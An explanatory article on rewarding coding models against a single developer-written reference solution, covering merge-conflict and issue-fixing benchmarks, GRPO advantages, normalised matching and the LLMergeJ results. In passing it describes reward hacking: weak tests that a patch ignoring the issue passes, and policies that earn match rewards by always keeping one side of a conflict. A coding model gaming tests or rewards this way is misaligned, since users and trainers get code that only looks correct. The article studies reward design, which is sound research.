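# Rewarding coding models against a single developer-written solution

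## What does training against one developer's solution involve?

A coding model is a language model that writes and changes software. Companies and researchers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and the model's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For many software tasks, the score can be based on a solution that a human developer wrote earlier and that is still in the project's repository (the store that holds its code and the history of every change). Papers call this the reference solution, the ground truth, the gold patch or the oracle patch.

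The reference solution is usually correct, but it is rarely the only correct one. A reward that compares new code with it can therefore give a low score to correct code that solves the problem differently. How often this happens depends on the task and the method of comparison.

### Two tasks with a recorded answer

Version control systems such as Git let several people edit the same files at once. Each person works on a separate copy, and a merge later combines the copies. Where two people changed the same stretch of code in different ways, Git cannot combine the edits by itself and leaves the stretch for a person to sort out. That stretch is a merge conflict hunk. Git can print it as a three-way diff, with markers between the versions:

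```
def connect(host, config):
<<<<<<< left
    timeout = 60
||||||| base
    timeout = 30
=======
    timeout = config.get("timeout", 30)
>>>>>>> right
    return open_socket(host, timeout)
```

The base version is the line as it stood before either developer touched it. The left developer doubled the waiting time from 30 seconds to 60. The right developer turned it into a setting that users can change, with 30 as the fallback. A sensible resolution keeps both intentions:

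```
    timeout = config.get("timeout", 60)
```

For *Merge-Bench*, Schesch and Ernst (2026) collected 7,938 such hunks from 1,439 public repositories in 11 programming languages. They replayed old merges in Git to reproduce the conflicts. They then found the unchanged lines just before and after each conflict in the file the developer committed, and used the text between them as the reference solution. They discarded hunks whose surrounding lines were missing or occurred twice, because their program might then extract the wrong text. They also discarded any resolution longer than the left, base and right versions combined, because it probably contained code from none of them.

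The other task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request filed against a project. The model receives the issue and the project's code, and has to resolve the issue by producing a patch, which is a set of changes to that code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) established this format. Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 90,000 pull requests, which are changes that developers propose, from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept those that maintainers had merged into the project, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without the developer's fix, and required the fix to turn at least one test from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

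Each task thus includes a fix, which serves as the reference solution, and fail-to-pass tests from the same pull request, which fail before the fix and pass after it. Pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the change and must still pass, check that the rest of the program still works. *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) represents a task as a triple of issue description, codebase and tests. The model can see only the description and the codebase while it works, and the outcome is 1 or 0 depending on the test results for the changed code. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes later benchmarks that extend the task to languages other than Python, issues that involve images, and longer pieces of work.

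The two tasks differ greatly in how much a good solution can vary. A merge resolution mostly recombines existing lines, so two competent developers may well write the same thing. The reference solutions in SWE-bench, by contrast, average 32.8 changed lines across 1.7 files, in codebases that average 438,000 lines. Two developers are unlikely to make identical changes of that size, and Jimenez and colleagues say that a model's solution may deviate from the developer's.

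### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The model being trained is called the policy. Its prompt contains either a conflict hunk or an issue plus some of the project's code. The policy assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the software draws one token at a time until the answer is complete. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and it often includes reasoning before the final code. Because the draw is random, the same policy produces different rollouts on the same task, and training depends on that variety.

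A verifier then scores each rollout. It can be any scoring procedure, such as a rule that compares two pieces of text, a run of the project's tests, or a trained model, which is called a reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, describes the rest as a short cycle: sample several answers to each of several questions, adjust the weights towards the correct answers, and repeat with the same questions. A training run may go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times.

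The name for this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models. Lambert, who worked on it, recalls that the team first meant to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". They changed the name because an answer can be verified even when it isn't the only right one. A program can check a sum by comparing it with the one right answer, but a programming task may have many right answers, and a unit test (a small program that runs the code on a known input and checks the output) can accept any of them without a list. Training against one developer's solution fits the discarded name better, since it treats one of the many right answers as the ground truth.

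In its simplest form, the reward is 1 if the model's output is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise (*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, 2026). This check is easy to write for arithmetic. For code, nearly all the difficulty is in determining equivalence, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike.

A reward also needs something to stand against. On an easy task every rollout may earn 1, and on a hard one a single 1 is remarkable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Li and colleagues describe as a dominant approach for issue-fixing models, deals with this by comparing rollouts with one another. The policy makes *G* attempts at the same task, the verifier returns rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, and the advantage of attempt *i* is

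$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Take a group of four in which only the first rollout succeeds, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The first reward lies 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below, which makes the standard deviation 0.433. The advantages come out at 1.73 for the first rollout and −0.58 for each of the other three.

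The update raises the probability of the tokens in the first rollout and lowers that of the tokens in the rest. Every token in a rollout, including the reasoning, gets the same advantage, so the signal doesn't identify the faulty line of code. GRPO also limits the size of each step. In Schesch and Ernst's training, for example, a positive advantage stopped raising a token's probability once it had risen by 20%, and a negative advantage stopped lowering it once it had fallen by 20%.

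If all four rewards are equal, whether the attempts all failed or all succeeded, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing. A rare success counts heavily. One success in a group of four has an advantage of 1.73, as above, and one in a group of sixteen, the size that Schesch and Ernst used, has an advantage of 3.87. Lambert attributes this to dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to tasks where nearly all rollouts had similar results. Some researchers omit the division for that reason, but this weakens the push from a single successful attempt at a hard problem.

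### Copying the solution instead

Supervised fine-tuning makes more direct use of the record and skips the attempts altogether. The trainer shows the model a task *x* together with the reference solution *y*, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π is the probability that the model gives to each token of the solution, given the task and the solution's earlier tokens. The loss falls as the model gets better at predicting the developer's text. Jimenez and colleagues trained their SWE-Llama models this way on patches from 37 other Python projects. They began with 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests, about 10,000 of which were short enough to use. Training a model to copy a patch does not require running it, so they could include pull requests without tests.

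The loss compares the model's output with the developer's solution token by token. If the developer named a variable `timeout` and the model assigns more probability to `wait`, the loss penalizes `wait` at that point, no matter how well the resulting program would have run. Schesch and Ernst, who trained a model called LLMergeJ to resolve merge conflicts, give this as one reason to prefer reinforcement learning. They argue that developers resolve similar conflicts in different but equivalent ways, so copying one of them produces misleading updates. They add that fine-tuning on finished answers cannot improve the reasoning that comes before an answer.

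The argument about reasoning holds wherever the training data contains only finished code. The argument about equivalent solutions is weaker than it appears, because a reward given only for reproducing the developer's text favours the same wording as fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning pushes the model towards that wording on every example, but GRPO with such a reward does so only if at least one rollout reproduces it. If none does, the rewards are all equal and the task does not change the policy.

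### One bug, two correct fixes

Suppose a project has a function that ought to return the larger of two whole numbers but, through a slip, returns the smaller. The developer fixed it by turning a comparison sign round:

```
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b: return a
    return b
```

A model leaves the faulty sign as it was and swaps the two results:

```
def larger(a, b):
    if a < b: return b
    return a
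```

The two functions return the same value for every pair of whole numbers, so they are semantically equivalent, meaning they behave identically on every valid input. Their text still differs, and tidying spaces or comments won't make it match. By contrast, the original buggy code differs from the developer's fix by a single character.

If a verifier rejects the model's version, that correct solution is a false negative. A false positive is a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. For example, if the project's only test calls the function with 2 and 5 and expects 5, a patch that always returns the second number passes, although it gives the wrong answer for 5 and 2.

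A false negative wastes a good attempt and also trains the model against it. In the group of four above, suppose the first rollout is the developer's fix, the second is the swapped version, and the other two are broken code. A perfect verifier would give rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. A verifier that rewards only the developer's text gives the second rollout an advantage of −0.58, the same as the broken code, so the update makes a correct fix less likely.

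### Ways of comparing, and the pull of the record

Trainers can score a model's attempt in five broad ways. A match gives credit only when the attempt equals the reference solution, either character for character or after a program has removed comments and formatting from both (a normalised match). Similarity gives partial credit for the text or structure they share. Tests run the attempt and compare its results with those the project's developers expected. An equivalence check tries to establish that the attempt and the reference solution behave alike, either by running both on many inputs or by proof. In model judgement, another model assesses the attempt, with or without seeing the reference solution.

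*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends tests as the main reward for issue fixing wherever a repository has them, with the other signals in support. However, *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* describes the fail-to-pass tests as derived from the original fix, so one developer's idea of the solution can shape both the code and the tests that check it.

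Comparing a model's patch with the developer's remains appealing mainly because so many developer patches are available. For *SWE-RL*, which rewarded patches for their similarity to the developer's, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) copied 4.6 million repositories and collected 24 million merged pull requests, about 11 million of which passed their first filters. Not all of those describe a bug, and the team applied further rules to choose its training tasks. SWE-bench, by contrast, required a linked issue and working tests, which reduced 90,000 pull requests to 2,294. According to Schesch and Ernst, 93 professional developers then annotated those tasks for a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified, and only 500 remained.

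Running code also takes a lot of resources. Before any test can run, someone has to install each old project with compatible libraries, while comparing two pieces of text requires no installation. Wei and colleagues cite both the resources needed to run code and the lack of ready environments as obstacles. Their training took 1,600 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, so a reward based on tests would have required about 819,000 test runs.

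Merge conflicts suit this approach especially well because every conflict that a developer has resolved already has an answer to train against. Schesch and Ernst argue that their method could therefore extend to millions of conflicts with no labelling, and that it leaves no test suite for a model to exploit. They also concede that the developer may have merged the code wrongly. A policy that reproduces the mistake would then earn the full reward, and comparing its output with the developer's resolution would not reveal the error.

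## How often do correct solutions differ from the developer's?

The harm from rewarding a model for matching the developer's solution depends on how often correct code differs from that solution and how often the solution is itself wrong. Correct bug fixes usually differ from the developer's. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compares developers' patches with correct patches from four models, on issues from SWE-bench and from SWE-bench-Live, a collection of more recent issues. For 77.29% of the issues, the patches included at least two different solutions, and for 11.21%, the four models and the developer produced five different solutions. The remaining issues include some that no model solved, so the share with at least two solutions is higher among issues that at least one model solved.

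Earlier, weaker models also wrote correct solutions that differed from the developer's. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined patches from SWE-agent, an early coding agent running on GPT-4. Of those that passed the tests, it classed 30.27% as correct but implemented differently from the developer's patch, and another 5.98% as more comprehensive.

These counts don't distinguish a renamed variable from a different design. The distinction matters for a reward because a program can remove differences in variable names before comparing solutions, but not differences in design.

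### Kinds of difference

Take a small program that prints the average score for a course:

```
def average(scores):
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)

def report(course):
    return f"{course.name}: {average(course.scores)}"
```

A user reports that the page crashes for a course with no scores, because the program divides by zero. The developer adds a check to `average`:

```
def average(scores):
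    if len(scores) == 0:
        return 0
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

A model might add a comment to the same code, or a blank line. Differences in formatting and comments are harmless, and a normalised match removes them. Names and structure are harder to deal with:

```
def average(scores):
    count = len(scores)
    return sum(scores) / count if count else 0
```

This version introduces a name that the developer didn't use and moves the check into the last line, but it returns the same value as the developer's version for every list of numbers. A program could rename local variables to a standard form before comparing the two versions, but it would need a separate rule for each way of rearranging the code, and no list of rules covers them all.

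The model could also put the fix somewhere else:

```
def report(course):
    mean = average(course.scores) if course.scores else 0
    return f"{course.name}: {mean}"
```

The page now prints 0, as it does with the developer's patch. However, `average` still crashes if another part of the program passes it an empty list, so the two patches behave the same on the reported problem but differently elsewhere.

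*Coherence Collapse* (2026), a study of why coding agents fail, found that for 93.7% of 350 SWE-bench issues solved by at least two models, all the successful models changed exactly the same functions. In one exception, an agent fixed a bug in Django, a Python web framework, by editing a different file from the developer's, and passed all the tests. The 93.7% figure compares models with one another, not with the developer, and models with similar training may share habits. It still suggests that solutions by people and models differ mostly in the code inside a function, and much less in which function they change.

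A fifth kind of difference concerns behaviour that the issue leaves open. The user asked only that the page stop crashing, which this patch also achieves:

```
def report(course):
    if not course.scores:
        return f"{course.name}: no scores yet"
    return f"{course.name}: {average(course.scores)}"
```

Some users would prefer this to a 0 that looks like a terrible average. But the two programs produce different output, so a verifier that runs both and compares the results would reject the patch, just as a text comparison would. The only way to tell that both are acceptable is to read the issue.

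Finally, the developer may have changed things that have nothing to do with the issue. Suppose the commit also contained this edit, where the minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign the new one:

```
-    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
+    return round(sum(scores) / len(scores), 2)
```

The reference solution also adds rounding that nobody asked for, so a model that fixes only the crash produces different results for most courses that have scores. Researchers call commits that mix a fix with other changes "tangled". According to *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020), only 22% to 38% of the changed lines in an average bug-fixing commit contribute to the fix. Much of the rest is documentation and tests. In production code, the code that users run, at least 60% of the changed lines contribute to the fix, and the share may be as high as 93%.

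Unrelated changes in a developer's pull request can distort test results as well as text comparisons. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found two training tasks whose tests checked only such changes, so a patch that ignored the issue earned the full reward.

### Merge conflicts leave fewer choices

A developer resolving a merge conflict starts with two finished pieces of code and usually keeps one or both. Dinella, Mytkowicz and colleagues (2021), in *DeepMerge*, collected conflicts from nearly 20,000 JavaScript repositories and found that in 80% of the resolutions, developers only selected and rearranged lines already in the conflict. In 70% of the resolutions, developers kept one of the existing versions whole. An earlier study of Java projects, which Dinella and colleagues cite, found that 87% of resolutions contained no new lines.

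The timeout conflict from the previous section belongs to the minority, because its resolution, `timeout = config.get("timeout", 60)`, is a line that neither developer wrote. Such conflicts look simpler when a program compares the versions token by token instead of line by line, because it can then merge the undisputed parts of a line automatically. *Program Merge Conflict Resolution via Neural Transformers* (Svyatkovskiy, Mytkowicz and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to conflicts in four languages. Of the small conflicts that remained, developers had resolved 74% by taking one side's tokens unchanged and 23% by placing one side's tokens after the other's.

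A recent pilot measured how far fixed rules can get. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, took 162 conflicts between pull requests by coding agents and split them into 1,635 hunks. They could locate the eventual resolution of 1,469 hunks in the project's later code. They then tried three trivial strategies on each:

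| Strategy | Hunks where it equals the recorded resolution |
|---|---|
| Keep the later pull request's version | 49.6% |
| Keep the earlier pull request's version | 28.4% |
| Keep both | 12.8% |
| Best of the three, chosen with hindsight | 76.2% |

The first three figures add up to more than 76.2% because two strategies sometimes give the same text. No usable method achieves the best-of-three figure, since picking the right strategy each time requires knowing the answer. But it means that for about three quarters of these hunks, at least one of the three strategies produces the recorded answer. A policy that samples sixteen attempts has a fair chance of producing that answer too, so a reward for matching can reinforce it. But a policy that always kept the later version, without reading the code, would earn the reward on half of these hunks. The sample is also narrow, with about ten hunks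 per conflict and only agents' pull requests.

A merge conflict can have several correct resolutions, even when there are few options to choose from. If one developer adds `import json` and another adds `import logging` at the same spot, the merged file normally works with the two lines in either order, but only the order chosen by the developer who resolved the conflict counts as an exact match. Dinella and colleagues point out that a dataset can contain the same conflict twice with different resolutions, in which case no merge program can match both.

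### Developers reviewing their own conflicts

Svyatkovskiy and colleagues asked developers whether they would accept a resolution to a merge conflict other than the one they had committed. Their model, MergeBERT, suggests up to three resolutions for each conflict. The team picked conflicts where no suggestion matched the committed resolution, ignoring whitespace. The conflicts came from eight large open-source projects, including the code editor VSCode, and from the previous 12 months, so that the developers would remember them. The team left out conflicts that involved only formatting or renaming. In half-hour interviews, 25 developers reviewed 122 of their own conflicts, with their original resolution available on the same page.

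For 66 of the 122 conflicts (54%), the developer accepted at least one suggestion. In 54 cases the suggestion was equivalent to the committed code: it put statements in a different order, say, or kept an import that the program didn't need. In one of these, two branches had given the same constant slightly different names:

```
SPAN_TARGET_ATTRIBUTE_NAME
SPAN_TARGET_APP_ID_ATTRIBUTE_NAME
```

MergeBERT kept the upper name. The developer had kept the lower one but told the interviewer that either was acceptable. In another 10 cases, the committed resolution included unrelated changes, and the developers said they would accept MergeBERT's suggestion and add those changes by hand.

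They rejected every suggestion for the other 56 conflicts. Resolving 20 of those required information from outside the conflicting files, such as a project-wide rule. The remaining 36 contained all the necessary information, but the suggestions were still wrong.

The study deliberately included only conflicts where MergeBERT had failed to match the developer's resolution, so these are hard cases. On the full test data, one of its three suggestions matched the developer's resolution about 75% of the time. If developers would accept a suggestion for 54% of the rest, they would accept one for about 88% of all conflicts, and a strict match would miss roughly 15% of the conflicts with an acceptable suggestion. This estimate is crude because the team selected the conflicts partly by hand, a team member sat in on each interview, and the developers judged the code by reading it. It also counts the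 best of three suggestions, whereas a reward scores one attempt at a time.

*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) suggests a higher rate. It used a model to compare proposed resolutions with the developer's, and checked the model's verdicts against 292 human labels of whether a resolution was desirable. Every resolution that the model accepted as a match was desirable, but it accepted only 64.6% of the desirable ones. The other 35.4% either differed from the developer's resolution or matched it in a way that the model failed to recognise. So even for merges, which suit a matching reward best, false negatives may make up between a seventh and a third of the good answers.

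### Bug fixes compared by running them

Rajan provides the most detailed comparison for bug fixes, using an agent's attempts at tasks from SWE-smith. The makers of SWE-smith created these tasks by inserting bugs into working code, so each reference solution reverses the inserted bug. They also released 5,016 recorded attempts, all of which had passed the tests, and used them to fine-tune a coding model. Rajan extracted a patch from 3,973 of these attempts, and only 280 of the patches matched the reference solution.

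A text match would therefore have rejected 93% of the patches that passed the tests. This fits the near-zero exact-match reward that Wei and colleagues saw in SWE-RL.

Rajan then ran some of the patches that differed, one for each task in 12 repositories. For each task, a language model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked the inputs that the issue described. The script ran twice on the reference solution, to exclude inputs with unstable results, and once on the agent's patch. Of the 873 patches with a clear result, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference solution on at least one input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the issue described.

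A difference on a described input suggests an error but doesn't prove one. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 patches against the issue and judged 60 of them to be wrong, which is 6.9% of the 873. It classed 91 as harmless, with differences in ordering, formatting or random draws, and couldn't decide about the other 18. One of the patches it judged wrong loaded only 400 of the 589 lexers (programs that split source code into tokens) that a library was supposed to offer.

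Rajan repeated the comparison on patches from R2E-Gym, whose tasks come from real commits:

| | SWE-smith | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Patches compared as text | 3,973 | 781 |
| Matched the reference solution | 280 (7.0%) | 111 (14.2%) |
| Differing patches run, with a clear result | 873 | 485 |
| Same behaviour on every input tried | 39% | 24% |
| Different only on inputs the issue doesn't describe | 41% | 59% |
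| Different on an input the issue describes | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| Judged wrong | 6.9% | 5.4% |

The two collections differ most in behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. Rajan attributes this to where the tasks came from. When someone breaks one condition in a working program, the surrounding code already determines nearly everything about how the repaired version should behave. A developer who writes a new feature has to decide what happens with empty input, what order results appear in and which errors the code raises, and the issue may mention none of this. A model has to make the same decisions, and there is no reason to expect its choices to match the developer's. Developers also add extras to such commits, and the reviewer counted differences caused by those extras as harmless.

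By contrast, R2E-Gym's share of exact matches is twice SWE-smith's. The two samples come from different projects, and the R2E-Gym figure counts one attempt per task, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, R2E-Gym's rate shows that real commits can include many small fixes that a model reproduces word for word.

The 6.9% is uncertain because no person labelled any of these patches. A second model, which hadn't seen the first model's verdicts, confirmed 56 of the 60 patches that the first had judged wrong but added 32 others. The rate is therefore 6.4% if one counts only the patches that both reviewers rejected, and 10.5% if one counts those that either rejected. Both reviewers belong to the same family of models as the one that wrote the scripts, so they may miss the same errors. Testing a dozen inputs can also miss a difference. The 361 SWE-smith patches that differed only on inputs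 outside the issue were not reviewed, and some of them may have broken something that used to work.

Even with those reservations, errors explain only a small part of the mismatch. If the higher estimate is right, about nine in ten of the patches that a text match would have rejected contained no error that reviewers could identify. Rajan found a still lower error rate in a third sample, confirming nine wrong fixes (2.3%) under a stricter review of 384 rewarded attempts from Open-SWE-Traces, a collection that Nvidia released in October 2026.

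### Mistakes in the developer's own code

In 15 of the harmless SWE-smith cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference solution did, because the restored code didn't match the issue a language model had written. But developers' fixes can also be wrong, and researchers have long counted how often they are.

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and had affected users. For concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with one another, the figure was 39%.

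The Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, allows a count on a much larger scale, because a commit that repairs an earlier one conventionally names it. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, used these references to find fixes that later needed fixing. Fixes from 2018 to 2023 drew 0.076 follow-up fixes each within two years, or about one for every 13. Size made a large difference:

| Lines changed by the fix | Follow-up fixes within two years, per fix |
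|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.023 |
| 6–10 | 0.057 |
| 21–40 | 0.138 |
| 81–160 | 0.351 |

The average SWE-bench reference solution, at 32.8 changed lines, would fall in the 21–40 row. The kernel is written mostly in C and its reviewers check changes unusually closely, so its rates don't apply directly to Python projects. A follow-up may also repair a side effect of a fix that did solve the original bug. But the count excludes errors that nobody has found yet, and Beale shows that there are many of these. From July to September 2026, after AI tools had come into wide use, kernel fixes more than six months old received about 3.5 times as many follow-ups as expected for their age. Part of that rise reflects more complete recording, but many of the errors had evidently been in accepted fixes for years.

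Figures for ordinary changes are similar. *RippleGUItester* (2026) identifies 11,910 Firefox pull requests that introduced new bugs despite review and testing. They make up 12.2% of all changes, which include new features and refactoring as well as bug fixes.

The test requirement in SWE-bench filters out some bad fixes. But a developer who overlooked a case in the code may well have overlooked it in the accompanying tests.

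The evidence on whether resolving merge conflicts introduces bugs is mixed. Svyatkovskiy and colleagues cite earlier research in which code from merge conflicts was twice as likely to contain bugs as other changes. That doesn't show that the resolutions caused the bugs, since conflicts tend to occur in complicated code that was already error-prone. Amaral (2020), in *What Could the Source Code History Tell Us About Errors*, tried to isolate the effect of the merge itself in 34 Apache projects written in Java. The study used an algorithm called SZZ, which starts from a bug fix and finds the earlier commit that last touched the lines the fix changed. SZZ identified 265 of 7,453 conflicting merges (3.56%) as the source of a bug, compared with 12.02% of all commits. *How (Not) to Find Bugs* (2020), the published version of the study, concludes that conflicting merges are no more likely to introduce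 bugs than regular commits.

The 3.56% is probably too low an estimate of wrong resolutions. When a developer resolves a conflict by dropping a line that the program needed, the later fix may only add the line back without changing any existing line, so basic SZZ has nothing to trace. Dropping code is common. *On the Correctness of Software Merge* (2026) compares developers' resolutions of Java conflicts with a formal definition of a correct merge. Where developers departed from that definition, they had mostly just picked from the existing changes or added edits that the merge didn't require. Either can be a deliberate and sensible decision, so a departure isn't necessarily a bug.

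Some one-sided resolutions of merge conflicts were never meant to be final. Git has options that settle every conflict in favour of one branch, and Dinella and colleagues suspect that developers typically use them to get the merge committed, then restore the missing work in later commits. They removed all one-sided resolutions from their data partly for that reason. In a training set that keeps them, the reference solution for such a conflict is unfinished code, and a model that correctly combined both developers' changes would score zero.

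## What does a model learn when only a match is rewarded?

LLMergeJ, the model that Schesch and Ernst trained to resolve Java merge conflicts, learned almost entirely from whether its output matched the developer's. Nobody ran the merged code or reviewed it. The model's output matched the developer's resolution, apart from comments and formatting, on 13.4% of test conflicts before training and 58.9% after. After training, the model also left far fewer conflicts for a person to resolve, and more often wrote code that differed from the developer's.

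### Small conflicts from popular projects

Schesch and Ernst drew their Java data from the projects with the most stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub. They set aside the top 1,000 projects for training and looked for test conflicts in the next 200. In each project they searched up to 1,000 branches, including deleted ones, because merges outside the main branch tend to be harder. Only 67 of the 1,000 training projects yielded usable hunks, for a total of 3,424. The test set, the Java part of Merge-Bench, has 806 hunks from 44 projects.

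The left, base and right versions of each hunk and the developer's resolution could each have at most 20 lines, and the whole conflict at most 512 tokens. The model also saw up to 20 unchanged lines on either side. Schesch and Ernst set these limits because they had little computing power. They concede that the limits may exclude some of the hardest conflicts, so the results probably overstate performance on merges in general.

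The format also leaves out the rest of the project. Some of the conflicts in Svyatkovskiy and colleagues' interviews couldn't be resolved reliably without that context, which LLMergeJ would not have had. LLMergeJ also resolved each hunk separately, so the reward couldn't reflect whether two hunks from the same merge were consistent, for example in using the same new name for a function.

### Four levels of reward

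The prompt asked the model to consider what both developers were trying to achieve and to return the whole snippet with the conflict resolved. If the intent was unclear, the model was to return the snippet with the conflict still in it. A program then scored the answer:

| Output | Resolution reward |
|---|---|
| Identical to the developer's text | 1.0 |
| Identical after normalisation | 0.5 |
| Conflict left in place | 0.1 |
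| Anything else | 0 |

The model earned one point for including a marked-off reasoning passage and another for putting its answer in a correctly formatted code block, regardless of the quality of either. A model that wrote brief reasoning and returned every conflict unchanged would earn 2.1 of the 3 available points.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so points that every rollout earns cancel out and matter only when a rollout misses one. Suppose that four of sixteen rollouts leave the conflict in place and twelve write code that doesn't match the developer's, one of the twelve in a broken code block. The four that leave the conflict each score 2.1, the eleven correctly formatted merges score 2, and the broken answer scores 1. The broken answer gets an advantage of −3.82, and the eleven merges get +0.15. For that one update, the formatting error makes non-matching merges slightly more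 likely. The effect is probably small, because even the untrained model formatted only 0.5% of its test answers wrongly.

GRPO scores answers relative to their group, so an answer that earns half marks can still be discouraged. If eight rollouts reproduce the developer's text and earn 1.0, while eight write the same code without the developer's comment and earn 0.5, the first eight get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Broken answers would also get −1 in a group where the other half matched exactly. Some penalty may be justified for leaving out the comment, since a merge that drops a useful comment has lost something.

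### What normalisation accepts and rejects

The program tests for a normalised match by applying the same steps to the model's answer and the reference solution, then comparing the results. It first deletes block comments, line comments and docstrings (descriptions that Python programmers write inside a function), using separate rules for each language. It then removes the spaces at the end of each line, and also those at the start except in languages such as Python, where indentation carries meaning. Finally, it reduces every remaining run of whitespace to a single space.

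Suppose the developer committed this:

```
    // wait at most a minute
    int limit = config.get("timeout", 60);
    open(host, limit);
```

and the model wrote this:

```
  int limit = config.get("timeout",   60);   /* seconds */
  open(host, limit);
```

Without comments, both snippets contain the same two statements. Removing the indentation and shortening the gap before `60` makes them identical, so the model earns 0.5.

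This procedure ignores fewer layout differences than a comparison of syntax trees would, although Schesch and Ernst liken the two. A syntax tree represents a program's structure without its layout, so `if(ready)` and `if (ready)` would be treated as the same. The steps they describe shorten whitespace but never add or completely remove a gap inside a line, so the two remain different.

| Difference from the developer's code | Same behaviour? | Normalised match? |
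|---|---|---|
| A comment is missing | Yes | Yes |
| The indentation is different | Yes, in Java | Yes |
| `if(ready)` instead of `if (ready)` | Yes | No |
| A local variable has another name throughout | Yes | No |
| Two imports are in the opposite order | Normally | No |
| A condition and its two branches are swapped | Yes | No |
| A printed message has one space instead of two | No | Yes |

Reordering is less of a problem for merges than for code in general. *LLM-based vs. Search-based Merge Conflict Resolution* (Campos Junior and Murta, 2026) cites earlier work that found that 98.6% of resolutions combining lines from both sides kept each side's lines in their original order. The two sides can still be interleaved in different ways, such as when each adds an import at the same spot.

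The last row of the table is a false positive. The program treats spaces inside quotation marks like any others, so it would accept a changed message or search pattern. Comment removal can cause similar errors. A web address contains two slashes, which also begin a Java comment, so a simple rule would delete the rest of the line and make two different addresses match. In Python, triple quotation marks enclose docstrings but also ordinary text such as database queries, so deleting everything between them could make two different queries match. Whether these errors occur depends on the language-specific rules, which Schesch and Ernst don't spell out.

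Such false positives are probably rare, because the rest of the snippet must still match the developer's code. They also earn only half the reward. The comparisons in the previous section suggest that rejecting equivalent code is a much larger problem.

Ignoring whitespace noticeably raises the share of model answers that match the developer's. aagit reports results on 1,129 C conflicts for *synthmerge*, a command-line tool that resolves Git conflicts with language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model from Google, matched the developer's text exactly on 55.2% of them. Its match rate rose to 60.7% when the comparison ignored all spacing differences except indentation, and to 63.4% when it collapsed all whitespace. On Merge-Bench's Java conflicts, where normalisation also removes comments, it raised the same model's match rate by 7.8 points and LLMergeJ's by 10.1.

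### What training changed

LLMergeJ began as a model with 14 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already trained to reason before answering. For each hunk, Schesch and Ernst drew 16 rollouts of up to 2,048 tokens. The whole run took four days on a single high-end graphics processor. These are the results on the 806 Java test hunks, with the 2025 commercial models used for comparison:

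| Model | Identical text | Normalised match (includes identical) | Different code | Conflict left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.7% | 62.5% | 34.1% | 3.4% |
| LLMergeJ | 48.8% | 58.9% | 35.5% | 5.6% |
| o3 Pro | 46.1% | 54.3% | 35.1% | 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.4% | 51.2% | 27.6% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 36.6% | 44.7% | 36.1% | 19.2% |
| Grok 4 | 33.4% | 39.7% | 17.9% | 42.4% |
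| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 12.9% | 16.6% | 8.7% | 74.7% |
| LLMergeJ before training | 9.3% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 70.7% |

Training reduced the share of unresolved conflicts by 65 percentage points. The share where the model's code matched the developer's rose by 45.5 points, and the share where it differed rose by 20.1. The model's attempts also became more accurate. Before training, it attempted 29% of the hunks and matched the developer on 47% of those. Afterwards, it attempted 94% and matched on 62%, even though it was now attempting conflicts it used to leave unresolved.

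The ranking is less certain than the improvement. Gemini leads LLMergeJ by 3.6 points, but with 806 hunks, each figure has a margin of error of about ±3.4 points, and more if hunks from one project resemble each other. LLMergeJ was also trained on thousands of Java resolutions, while the commercial models got only a prompt without examples. It may have learned in part how Java developers usually order lines or word comments, which would raise its match rate without making its merges more correct.

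A model can also raise its match rate by learning to keep one side of a conflict, which was enough for about half of Subramanian and colleagues' hunks. Schesch and Ernst report no such baseline, so their results don't show how much of LLMergeJ's 58.9% a fixed rule could have achieved on the same conflicts.

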